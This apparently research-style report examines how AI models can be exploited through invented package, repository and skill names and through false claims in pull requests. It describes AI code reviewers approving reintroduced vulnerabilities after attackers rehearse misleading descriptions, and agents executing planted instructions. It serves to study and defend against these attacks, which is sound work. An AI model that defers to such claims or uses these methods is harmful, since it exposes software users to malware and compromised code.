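### Churilov's replication

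In April 2026 Churilov gave the same 39,969 prompts to five newer models. About half the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and half were written by a language model, and they were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers after a few were lost.

Deciding which names were invented was harder than collecting them. In the first three versions, Churilov compared the names with lists of packages from 2025, and so counted some newer packages as invented. Churilov also counted correct code as wrong, because Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For the fourth version, published in November 2026, Churilov looked up each name in the live registry by two methods, on two occasions at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as missing only if all four checks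 failed to find it. The error rates fell by about a fifth.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
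| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other. For nearly a third of the prompts, it refused or returned no usable code, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so a programmer using the model normally might see different figures.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did significantly worse than the two Claude models but about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has therefore closed, at least among leading models. But the best models have not improved. The lowest rate was 3.59% in Spracklen and colleagues' study, for GPT-4 Turbo, and 3.63% in the new study.

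The true rates could be somewhat higher. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them. Invented names also made up about 5% of mentions when a language model wrote the prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for Stack Overflow questions, which suggests that testing with common questions understates the problem. However, Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that looks things up might avoid many of these errors.

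The most useful result for an attacker is that the errors are concentrated in a small share of the names. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five models invented the same 104 of them. Those 104 make up less than 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. They appeared about 26 times each on average, while the other names averaged fewer than two appearances. Each prompt ran only once per model, so these figures show that names recur across different questions but not whether repeating a question would produce the same name, which Spracklen and colleagues had tested.

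Churilov suggests two reasons why models from four companies make the same mistakes. One is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on similar text. The other is that models apply naming conventions too broadly and produce the name a package would have if it followed them. Just over half of the shared names (54) differ by a single character from a real package's name.

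An attacker could not register all 104 names. Four of the npm names are in a namespace where only the owner can publish, and PyPI's rules block an unknown number of the Python names. Finding the names is cheap, however. Churilov estimates that the model fees for the whole study were about $1,160.

### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov accidentally published the shared names, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts registrations. Churilov fixed the analysis in advance and compared the published names with private ones that four of the five models had invented. Matching the two groups for how common and how long the names were left 87 published names and 101 private ones. By 7 November 2026, about six months after the list became public, people had registered none of the published names and two of the private ones.

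People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in the collection, or 1.1%. The rate was about the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

These numbers rule out a rush to register the published names but not a moderate effect. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably detect only a jump from about 1% to 10.5%. Even if publication had doubled the usual rate, the chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names would have been roughly one in seven. Few people may have noticed the list, too. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and the only other known copy is one somebody made of the code repository. The result is weak evidence of what would happen to a list that circulated among criminals.

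The study also can't show whether models' mistakes lead people to register the invented names, since it included only names that a model had invented. Testing this would require a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model produces. PyPI holds about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, so people register plausible names all the time. A programmer who asks a model what to call a new package might also get one of the names the model tends to invent.

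A registration does not prove an attack. Of the 25 registered names, one carried malware, which npm removed. Two held empty packages, one of which its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from 1 to 23.

Even a malware record is not conclusive, because some researchers publish suspicious packages to demonstrate a weakness and claim a reward. Churilov consulted the vulnerability database OSV. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, reports that such researchers accounted for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV from October 2024 to January 2025.

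Besides the 2,282, Churilov found at least 23 names suggested by the models that had hosted malware before the study began. Thirteen are on npm, which has replaced the malware with its own placeholders, so nobody else can take those names while the placeholders stay. The other ten are on PyPI, where the packages are gone.

These cases are more worrying than ordinary invented names, since somebody has already thought the name worth attacking and models still recommend it. But they are weak evidence that hallucination led to the attacks. The models may have learned the names from text written while the packages were available, rather than invented them.

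### What the reported incidents show

A convincing case of slopsquatting would show that a model invented the name, that an attacker used it, and that a model's answer led a victim to it. None of the main reports so far shows all three, and those with the best evidence of hallucination tend to have the weakest evidence of an attack.

The clearest hallucination is react-codeshift, an npm package name that blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the name to a single change to a public project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written "skills", which are files of instructions for AI agents. Other people copied the files, and by January the name appeared in 237 repositories. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026, before anyone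 else did.

The empty package got about 74 downloads on its first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. Eriksen says that unused packages normally get a burst of downloads from automated scanners and then none, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. That inference is reasonable, but the numbers are very small, and a person following the same instructions would produce the same downloads. No attacker was involved, and nobody was harmed.

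A single mistake by the model may have been enough, because people then repeated it by copying the files. Running a prompt ten times or measuring an error rate would not reveal this kind of danger.

People can also make this mistake without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes official documentation for a database library that told users to run a package that did not exist.

Durnas, also at Aikido, describes a real attack with a less certain origin. Someone published malware on npm under a shortened version of a real code-checking tool's name, and in early February the package still had 233 downloads a week. Either a model or a person might well shorten the name that way, and Durnas admits that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. OpenSourceMalware also describes an npm package with 168,000 downloads that was still available after someone reported it. Download counts can't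 show how many users got the name from a model.

*Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, extends the idea to web addresses. Unit 42 asked two models 685,339 questions about the websites of 913 brands and collected 2.1 million addresses. About 37% of them did not work. If an address's domain was unregistered, Unit 42 put the domain on a watch list to see who would register it.

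Unit 42 describes six cases in which someone it considers malicious gained control of the domain. One domain imitated a postal service's online marketplace. Both models had produced it on 8 March 2026, and 23 days later an attacker registered it and put up a site that stole payment details. In another case the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app.

These were real attacks using names that models had predicted, but Unit 42 does not show that the attackers got the names from a model or that a model sent anyone to the sites. In the marketplace case, it notes that the attacker built the site with an AI coding assistant, but this does not establish whether the assistant suggested the address. Fraudsters have long added words such as "login" or "business" to a brand's name, and a model trained on the web would learn the same pattern.

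The case of a bank in the United Arab Emirates supports the simpler explanation. An attacker registered the bank-related domain on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it and before one of the two models was released. Unit 42 takes this to confirm that people and models arrive at the same names independently. If they do, the attackers in the other cases may not have needed a model either.

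The predictions are also hard to evaluate. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains, but its own breakdown shows only about 87,600 non-working addresses with an unregistered parent domain. Six matches are few by either count, and a list of obvious variations on 913 brand names might have produced as many. The method could still be useful to defenders, because they can watch a domain without knowing how an attacker will choose it.

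The "Flooding Dropper" campaign of August 2026 is the largest attack that anyone has linked to slopsquatting, but also the one with the weakest connection to it. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 malicious components, whose names often combine a few recurring terms with other words, but does not mention hallucination.

The label comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, whose text is more tentative than its headline. It says the packages appear to use "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", a remark that The Hacker News (2026) repeats. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) calls what seems to be the same campaign typosquatting, in which attackers imitate the names of real packages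 and wait for people to confuse them. Asking a few popular models for relevant code would show whether they ever produce these names, but Sonatype reports no such test.

Sonatype gives the packages a CVSS score of 8.7. That score describes what the malware does to a computer, so it would be the same whether the victim had followed a model's advice or misread a name.

### Agents that fetch things by name

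Agents look up many things besides packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, the addresses of GitHub projects and the identifiers of ClawHub skills, and calls the resulting attack HalluSquatting. A GitHub address consists of the owner's name and the project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so when they ask an agent to fetch the project, the agent has to supply the owner's name. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw and similar programs.

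The highest reported rates of invented identifiers are 85% for repository requests and 100% for skill installations, but the results vary enormously with the project, the model and the application. "Hallucination" here also includes naming the wrong owner for a real project.

The first experiment used six models without tools. Spira and colleagues asked each model 100 times for the command to fetch each of 15 popular projects. The models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for the five projects created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for the ten created in 2025. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a 2025 project, the model never gave the right address. The owner named in a project's address is arbitrary, so a model that finished training before the project existed can only guess it.

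An attacker can use only some of the errors counted in the 92.4%. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named a GitHub owner that did not exist, so anyone could have registered that name. Many of the other answers pointed to existing accounts, which an attacker would not normally control.

Whether the agent searches the web before it fetches the project makes a greater difference. In 1,381 usable runs of the coding agent Cursor CLI, the agent got the project's address right 93.4% of the time when it searched first and 0.9% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs.

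Whether the agent searched depended partly on how the user phrased the request. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, the agent searched in 99% of runs when the user told it to fetch the project, and got 12% of the addresses wrong. When the user asked it to write out the command instead, it searched in 2% of runs and got 98% of the addresses wrong. A single exploitability rating for the model would hide nearly all of this difference between the two requests.

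Spira and colleagues then tried the complete attack on one recent project, for which most of the models gave the same wrong address. They registered that address and put a harmless copy of the project there, adding malicious instructions only on their own machines. Six coding assistants fetched the wrong project and carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the instructions. Other projects would probably give lower rates, because the agreement between models made this one a good opportunity for an attacker.

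The rate was higher for skills. In an experiment with 14 skills, the assistant produced an unregistered identifier for 127 of 140 requests. Usually it had dropped a word from the skill's name or guessed the identifier from a displayed title that didn't match it. But Spira and colleagues chose these skills because their names invited such errors, so the result doesn't estimate the rate across the whole marketplace. A person guessing the identifier from the title would often make the same mistake, so this is closer to ordinary name confusion than to inventing a package.

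The experiments show that the attack works against agents people really use. They provide no evidence that criminals have tried it.

### Where defenders can intervene

Training models to invent fewer names is the most obvious remedy, but the lowest rate of invented names has barely changed since 2024. Spracklen and three colleagues have developed a more targeted method, adaptive unlearning, which suppresses invented package names. It uses the registry to identify them, so, as the four acknowledge, it can miss an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Judging by Churilov's figures, this would affect about 1% of names, though these may include the most dangerous ones.

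Retraining has two further limits. If one company corrects its model, other companies' models will still produce the invented names they had in common with it. A company also cannot train its model on the ownership of a project that does not exist yet.

Developers can also change decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. The simplest setting, temperature, controls how often the model picks less likely words. In Unit 42's tests, lowering it from 1.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of non-working addresses from 43.1% to 32.5%, but at 0.1 the share was 34.6%. A low temperature removes some random errors but leaves the consistent ones, which are more useful to an attacker.

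A stricter form of decoding would let a model name only packages on a fixed list. A live copy of the registry would include whatever attackers had registered. An older copy would leave out their recent packages but also some genuine ones. Churilov's corrections give an idea of how many genuine packages a list can miss. Churilov rechecked 2,464 names that were missing from the 2025 lists and found that 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them.

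Checking names at installation has the same weakness if it only confirms that the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and used a program to judge each package they recommended. The program flagged 179 of 823 recommendations as hallucinated, but about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them. The program flagged them because their descriptions and other details looked suspicious, a method that catches careless attackers and probably some innocent packages too. Durnas recommends looking at who published a package and when.

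For agents, requiring a search before every download looks like the best fix available now. Spira and colleagues recommend building the search into the download tool so that it doesn't depend on the model's choice or the user's phrasing. Some errors would remain, since 6.6% of the addresses in their Cursor CLI runs were wrong even after a search. One project shared its name with others, and searches often failed to find the right one.

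Registries can protect users of every model by reserving or prohibiting invented names. A short list would cover many of the errors because they are concentrated in a few names. Excluding the four npm names that outsiders can't register, the shared names account for about 40% of all invented mentions in Churilov's study. The list would need regular updates as models change, and it would do little about the thousands of rarer names.

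This would be harder for GitHub, because any number of owners can use the same project name. Spira and colleagues suggest forbidding new owners from reusing existing names. That would disrupt normal work, since programmers routinely copy a project into their own accounts without renaming it. Reserving the few most likely wrong addresses for each popular new project seems more practical.

When Spira and colleagues reported their findings, most of the companies that replied said the problem was not theirs to fix. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior" and that the risk came from models and agents. Cursor excluded the report because its bug bounty does not cover prompt injection. Anthropic cited its exclusions for hallucinations and dependency hijacking, and said the agents were other companies' products. Google passed the report to a product team,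 and the makers of the coding assistant Cline said they would consider warnings or guardrails.

ClawHub gave the most constructive answer. It argued that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills for malicious content before users can download them, but it agreed that invented identifiers are a risk. It is considering reserving the riskiest names and requiring assistants to confirm a skill's identity through a search before installing it.

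## Whether deference to claims can be turned into a dependable attack

An attacker can exploit an invented package name by registering it, but to exploit deference to claims, the attacker has to put a false statement, such as that the security team has approved a change, where the model will read it. The effect depends on what the model can decide or do. A chatbot that only answers questions might repeat the falsehood, but an agent that approves code, resets passwords or pays invoices might act on it.

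The success of such an attack is also harder to predict. Anyone can ask a model the same question a hundred times and count how often it returns a given package name, but a false claim that persuades one model about one piece of code may fail with another. To have a dependable attack, the attacker needs good reason to expect success against a chosen target. The best evidence on this comes from automated code review.

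### Misleading a code reviewer

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project through a pull request, which contains the new code and a description of what it does. A reviewer, increasingly a language model, checks the request before the project accepts it. Whoever proposes the change also writes the description, so an attacker can submit harmful code with a reassuring description.

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models find fewer vulnerabilities when told that code is safe. The test used 250 vulnerable files from real projects and their repaired versions, excluding three vulnerable files that were empty. Four models judged every file under five versions of the request. One version was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two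 suggested or asserted that it had none.

The table compares the neutral request with the firm assertion that there was no vulnerability. The last two columns count only cases in which the researchers confirmed by hand that the model had identified the real vulnerability.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Flagged, told the code is safe | Real vulnerability found, neutral | Found, told the code is safe |
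|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

The share of vulnerable files that the models flagged fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. These figures overstate the damage, especially for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the neutral request, the four models also flagged 68% to 97% of the repaired files, so a flag was weak evidence of a vulnerability. The share of real vulnerabilities found fell by 28 points for GPT-4o-mini and about 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than 4 for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

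In this experiment the false claim was part of the request, which an attacker doesn't normally write. The researchers therefore moved the claims into pull requests that undid past security fixes. They first tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on the 34 vulnerabilities that all four models had missed when told the code was safe. They used a fixed template to present each change as a security improvement. Copilot recommended accepting six of the changes and gave unclear advice on another six.

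The reported success rate of 35% counts all 12 changes, while counting only clear approvals gives 18%. Both figures are probably higher than an attacker could generally expect, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities that models already tended to miss. When they told Copilot to ignore the description and look only at the code, it rejected all 12.

The second target was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which some open-source projects use to review pull requests automatically. Mitropoulos and colleagues copied the review settings of ten such projects onto their own machines and tried to reintroduce 17 past vulnerabilities. They used another instance of Claude Code to write the misleading descriptions. The reviewer approved nine changes at the first attempt, gave unclear advice on four and rejected four.

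For the eight changes the reviewer had not approved, the attacking agent could rewrite the description up to three times in response to the reviewer's objections, and seven of them then passed. One of the 16 successful changes still passed after the researchers removed the description and told the reviewer to ignore all other text around the code, so they attributed 15 successes out of 17, or 88%, to the misleading text. The difference between this rate and the 35% for Copilot is weak evidence of which product is safer, because the vulnerabilities, the underlying models and the number of attempts all differed.

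Removing the description made Claude Code reject 11 of the 16 changes that had got through. Adding an instruction to ignore the remaining text around the code raised the total rejected to 16 of 17 (94%), including the one change that had never passed. Some of the reviews still referred to the text the model had been told to ignore.

### The value of rehearsal

A later version of the study drops the Copilot test, adds the automated review service CodeRabbit, and allows up to ten rewrites. With no misleading text, Claude Code accepted 1 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit accepted 3 of 16. After the rewrites, they accepted 17 of 17 and 15 of 16.

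An attacker who submitted enough changes might get some through by luck, so Mitropoulos and colleagues tested how much luck could explain. They took the changes that the reviewers had rejected when there was no misleading text and had each reviewed ten more times. Claude Code accepted 4% of these submissions and CodeRabbit 8%. They then generated ten new descriptions, without using the reviewer's feedback, for each of the 17 changes that had passed only after rewriting. Claude Code accepted 14% of these and CodeRabbit 4%, and none of the accepted ones passed all five further reviews.

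Feedback therefore accounts for most of the attack's dependability. Attackers can often get it in private, because open-source projects tend to publish their review settings. They can test descriptions on a copy of the reviewer until one works, and the project sees only the final version. If a company keeps its settings secret, its reviewer is harder to copy exactly, though an attacker could still test descriptions on the same model.

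*ALIBI* (2026) found a similar pattern with false safety claims in code comments. An attacking model that adapted its comments to the target succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four vulnerability detectors, far more often than simple comments that did not adapt. However, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples. The stronger models may explain the difference, or Thornton's attacks may have been less persistent.

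A successful attack also requires more than an AI reviewer's approval. Most projects that use AI review still have people check the code. Mitropoulos and colleagues expect that their descriptions would make a human reviewer suspicious, but they did not test this. They also did not prove that undoing a repair always brought the vulnerability back, since other code in the project might block it.

### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

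In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of claims. They reversed 150 past security fixes and paired each with 15 kinds of misleading description, producing 2,250 malicious pull requests. They kept the 1,062 that at least one of two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved. Each of eight models then reviewed every remaining request once. The models could search the project's code, and their instructions did not mention security.

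| Model | Overall standing | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Top two | Rejected over 90% of changes described in unfamiliar jargon |
| GPT-5.5 | Top two | Also rejected over 90% of those described in jargon |
| GLM-5 | Third | Did worst when the description claimed earlier approval |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Lower group | Rejected 80% of changes accompanied by emotional appeals |
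| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lower group | Often accepted claims about outside approval |
| Kimi K2.5 | Lower group | Rejected 30% to 40% of changes described in jargon |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Usually in the bottom two | Often repeated the attacker's justification as its own |
| Grok Code Fast | Usually in the bottom two | Rejected 10% of changes accompanied by emotional appeals |

The selection makes Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano look worse than they would on the full set, because every remaining change had already fooled at least one of them. The benchmark also contains no legitimate changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Melo and colleagues partly guard against this by recording whether the model gave a security reason for rejecting a change. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave one for more than 80% of the SQL injection changes. For changes in which a program uses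 memory it has already released, they gave one only 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The models often noticed these memory errors but didn't explain how an attacker could exploit them.

The most successful claims were ones the reviewer could not check, such as an earlier approval, an expert's assessment or a requirement of some other software. Some of the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of changes that came with a claim of earlier approval or outside compatibility. Claims that the code could contradict were less successful. For example, if a description mentions new tests and the change contains none, the reviewer can see that they are missing.

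The evidence that the claim caused the approval is clearest for GLM-5. When it approved a change because of a supposed earlier approval, it rejected the same code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time, so it could evidently recognize the problem in most of these changes.

An attacker would still need to know which model was reviewing. Emotional appeals worked very well on Grok Code Fast and badly on DeepSeek V4-Flash, which responded to urgent language by reasoning longer. The two best models also resisted in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% but investigated the code more thoroughly than any other model.

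Melo and colleagues gave the attacker only one attempt per change and no feedback. Their results suggest that the best models resist most claims on the first attempt, but don't show how well they would resist the rewriting that defeated Claude Code.

### What makes models defer more

Models accept reassurance more readily than warnings. Liu and Gao gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were true, some were false claims that a missing safety check was present, and some were false claims that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions.

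False reassurance reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points in one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

Mitropoulos and colleagues had also reported that reassurance had much more effect than warnings. But the models they tested already flagged most of the repaired files, so warnings could add few false alarms. Liu and Gao reduced this problem by comparing each false note with a true note about the same operation and measuring how far the false note moved the verdict towards its claim. Reassurance still had more effect, by about 16 points on average. Attackers who want harmful code accepted therefore need reassurance, the kind of claim that models scrutinize least.

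The position and number of claims also matter, at least in small models. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five models exam questions along with a fictitious expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. All five agreed with the wrong answer more often, by up to 9.9 percentage points, when the endorsement came after the question instead of before it.

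Using several experts instead of one had a larger effect. One version of Llama 3.0 agreed with a single expert 34% to 46% of the time and with several experts 61% to 62%. The version trained to follow instructions agreed with several experts 96% of the time. These rates include questions that a model might have got wrong anyway. The models are also much smaller than those in most commercial agents.

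Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. When a model gave in, the expert's assertion contributed more than the expert's credentials. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) fits this result. It challenged nine reasoning models on questions they had answered correctly, disputing each answer eight times in different ways.

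Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming to be an expert without naming another answer was generally the least effective. An impersonator may therefore gain more by making a specific false statement than by claiming expertise.

The models differed greatly in how well they withstood repeated challenges. The model labeled Claude 4.5 in the study abandoned a correct answer at least once in 347 of 664 conversations, compared with 30 of 621 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Models often returned to the right answer later, but that would not help if an agent had already approved a payment.

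Earlier models gave in to repeated persuasion more easily. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), three rounds of misleading persuasion cut GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult exam questions from 56% to 27%. But when GPT-4o started with a wrong answer, three rounds of correct persuasion led it to the right one 85% of the time. Training models to resist all persuasion would make them resist valid corrections too, so Tan and colleagues trained a small model on both misleading and correct persuasion. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%.

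### Whether sycophancy scores predict successful attacks

None of these studies tested whether sycophancy benchmarks predict how easily an attacker could mislead an agent. If the benchmarks did predict this, they would give security teams an easy way to measure exploitability. But results for the few models that appear in more than one study give some reason to doubt it.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) measured how often 22 models adopted a wrong answer that a supposed expert had endorsed. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini did fairly well at 18%, but its detection rate fell from 97% to 4% when Mitropoulos and colleagues told it that code was safe.

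Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better still in PARROT, at 11% or less. But Claude 4.5 was the least steady of the nine reasoning models when challenged repeatedly, and Claude Code, which used Sonnet 4.5 by default at the time, approved most of the misleading pull requests. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different tasks and numbers of attempts, and may not have used the same version of each model.

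Sycophancy tests do not agree well with each other. Celebi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, whose four tests had correlations below 0.3. Sycophancy and exploitability are probably somewhat related, since recent large models tended to do best in both PARROT and SEVRA-BENCH, but general capability could explain that. A proper test would measure sycophancy in one set of models, then give an attacker the same number of attempts against an agent built on each.

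### Removing the claim or checking it

The experiments mostly agree that telling a model to distrust a claim is a less reliable defence than removing the claim or having something else check it. Instructions worked for Copilot, but Liu and Gao's best instruction, which presented reassurances as claims to verify, gained 18 points on one set of functions and did not repeat that gain on another.

Removing the misleading text works if all of it is removed. In the later version of the code-review study, Claude Code still accepted 5 of 17 changes after the researchers removed the description, and CodeRabbit still accepted 11 of 16. When they also removed the programmer's shorter notes on the change and the comments in the code, each reviewer accepted only the changes it also accepted when there was no misleading text. For CodeRabbit, either the notes or the comments could be enough to convey the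 false claim.

Removing all this text also deprives the reviewer of honest explanations. Liu and Gao tried a less drastic method. They had the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showed the reviewer which notes were false. This raised accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

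Both methods need code to examine. A customer-service agent often has no equivalent to check, because nothing in a conversation can prove that the person typing owns the account. Another part of the system has to verify ownership before the agent acts.

### Pranks, authorized tests and crimes

Cases outside the laboratory vary in how much the chatbot could do and whether anyone lost anything. In the best-known prank, from 2023, a visitor to a car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar, but the chatbot had no power to complete the sale. In experiments that began in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small office shop, and staff talked it into discounts. This is better evidence of deference leading to a loss, but the money was Anthropic's own and the customers were there partly to test the model.

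Security researchers working with permission have produced stronger results. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug-bounty company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. In one method, De Ceukelaire forged an e-mail address so that the chatbot treated a request as coming from a real customer. An attacker could then use a feature meant for sending customers a copy of their conversation to send a fraudulent message from the company's own address. The companies took the problem seriously enough to pay for these reports, but the payments are not evidence that criminals had used it.

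The largest crime in this group involved Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how attackers disguised their location to match the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the e-mail address on the account. *Meta AI Support Breach* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the attackers had potentially compromised 20,225 accounts, and that criminals sold stolen account names online. *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) treats the accounts as definitely stolen.

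Reports also differ on the details. Tech Times says the fault lasted six weeks, while Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes months of abuse. Whittaker says the method worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Tangermann says that changing the e-mail address let the attackers complete that step.

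The attack was clearly dependable, but it is uncertain how much it relied on the model's deference. The assistant acted on an implied claim of ownership, but the system also let it do so without proof. Tech Times reports that the support system did not verify e-mail addresses. If so, an ordinary web form without that check would have been just as easy to abuse, and a more sceptical model would have been a poor substitute for the check.

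Official statistics do not yet show how often fraudsters trick AI agents into making payments. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British think tank RUSI in December 2026, examines who should bear the loss when this happens. It cites a 370% rise in UK fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler. That figure includes scams in which criminals use AI to deceive people, so it does not show how often anyone deceives an agent.

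### Prompt injection and social engineering

Attacks that exploit deference to claims overlap with prompt injection, which security teams already recognize and have some defences against, so a sceptic could object that they are nothing more than that. If a web page contains a false claim that an agent's owner has authorized a payment, along with an order to pay, the attack uses both the false claim and an unauthorized instruction, and the instruction makes it a prompt injection. De Ceukelaire's method also combined a false identity with an instruction typed into the chat.

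A false claim can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Suppose a project's owner asks a model to review a pull request, including its description. If the description falsely claims that another program already performs a safety check, the model can follow only the owner's instructions and still reach the wrong verdict. Even a defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would not help, because the model would correctly treat the claim as data and still rely on it.

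A tester can distinguish deference to a claim from obedience to an instruction by removing every instruction from the attacker's text and trying again. If the attack still works, the model has deferred to a claim. The distinction matters for repairs because a filter that detects hidden commands may let through a false statement that contains no command.

Melo and colleagues call these attacks social engineering, which is also fair. That term refers to the attacker deceiving whoever makes the decision, while deference is the weakness in the model that makes the deception work. People have the same weakness, and fraudsters were persuading support staff to reset passwords long before chatbots existed.

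An attacker who wants to deceive a particular employee usually gets only a few attempts, and each one may arouse suspicion. With a model, the attacker can test claims in private by copying or querying it. The copy that is eventually attacked has no memory of failed attempts against another copy, and it may give much the same answer as in testing. Many organizations also use the same model, so a claim that works against one organization may work against others with similar settings.

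## The same flaws scored by each method

Three cases can be used to compare the methods. In the first, a coding agent installs a package whose name its model invented and an attacker registered. In the second, an automated code reviewer accepts a false claim that a harmful change is safe. In the third, a chatbot flatters a distressed user and encourages a rash plan, with no attacker present.

All the scores for these cases are illustrative, since no vendor or public database has assigned them. The CVSS scores were calculated by hand, not with FIRST's online calculator, using the algorithm in code published by FIRST and Red Hat (2023) and the lookup table in Debian's *constants4.py*.

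### Two CVSS scores for each attack

For the invented package, the analyst must first decide which system is vulnerable. Suppose the agent runs on a programmer's computer with the programmer's own rights. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) discusses a simple PDF reader that lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer. It counts no harm to a subsequent system, because the reader has no security domain of its own. By the same reasoning, the agent and the computer are one vulnerable system, and a package that takes over the computer does High damage to its confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the agent also installs packages without help, the analyst can set the exploitability metrics to `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` and the impact metrics to `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H`, with None for the three that cover subsequent systems. The score is 9.3, or Critical. This is the broad reading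 of the flaw.

A second analyst could treat the model as the vulnerable system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) counts a component that serves only one system, such as a database used only by one smart speaker, as part of that system. But thousands of products may use the same model, so it can count as a system in its own right. The analyst would then score the loss of integrity to the model as Low and the damage to the computer, now a subsequent system, as High.

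On this narrow reading, Attack Requirements can be Present, because the model invents the name in only some runs and the attacker cannot choose which. User Interaction can be Passive, because a programmer started the task. One of FIRST's examples of passive interaction is running a program that calls a malicious file planted on the system. The vector becomes

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`

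and the score falls to 5.8, or Medium.

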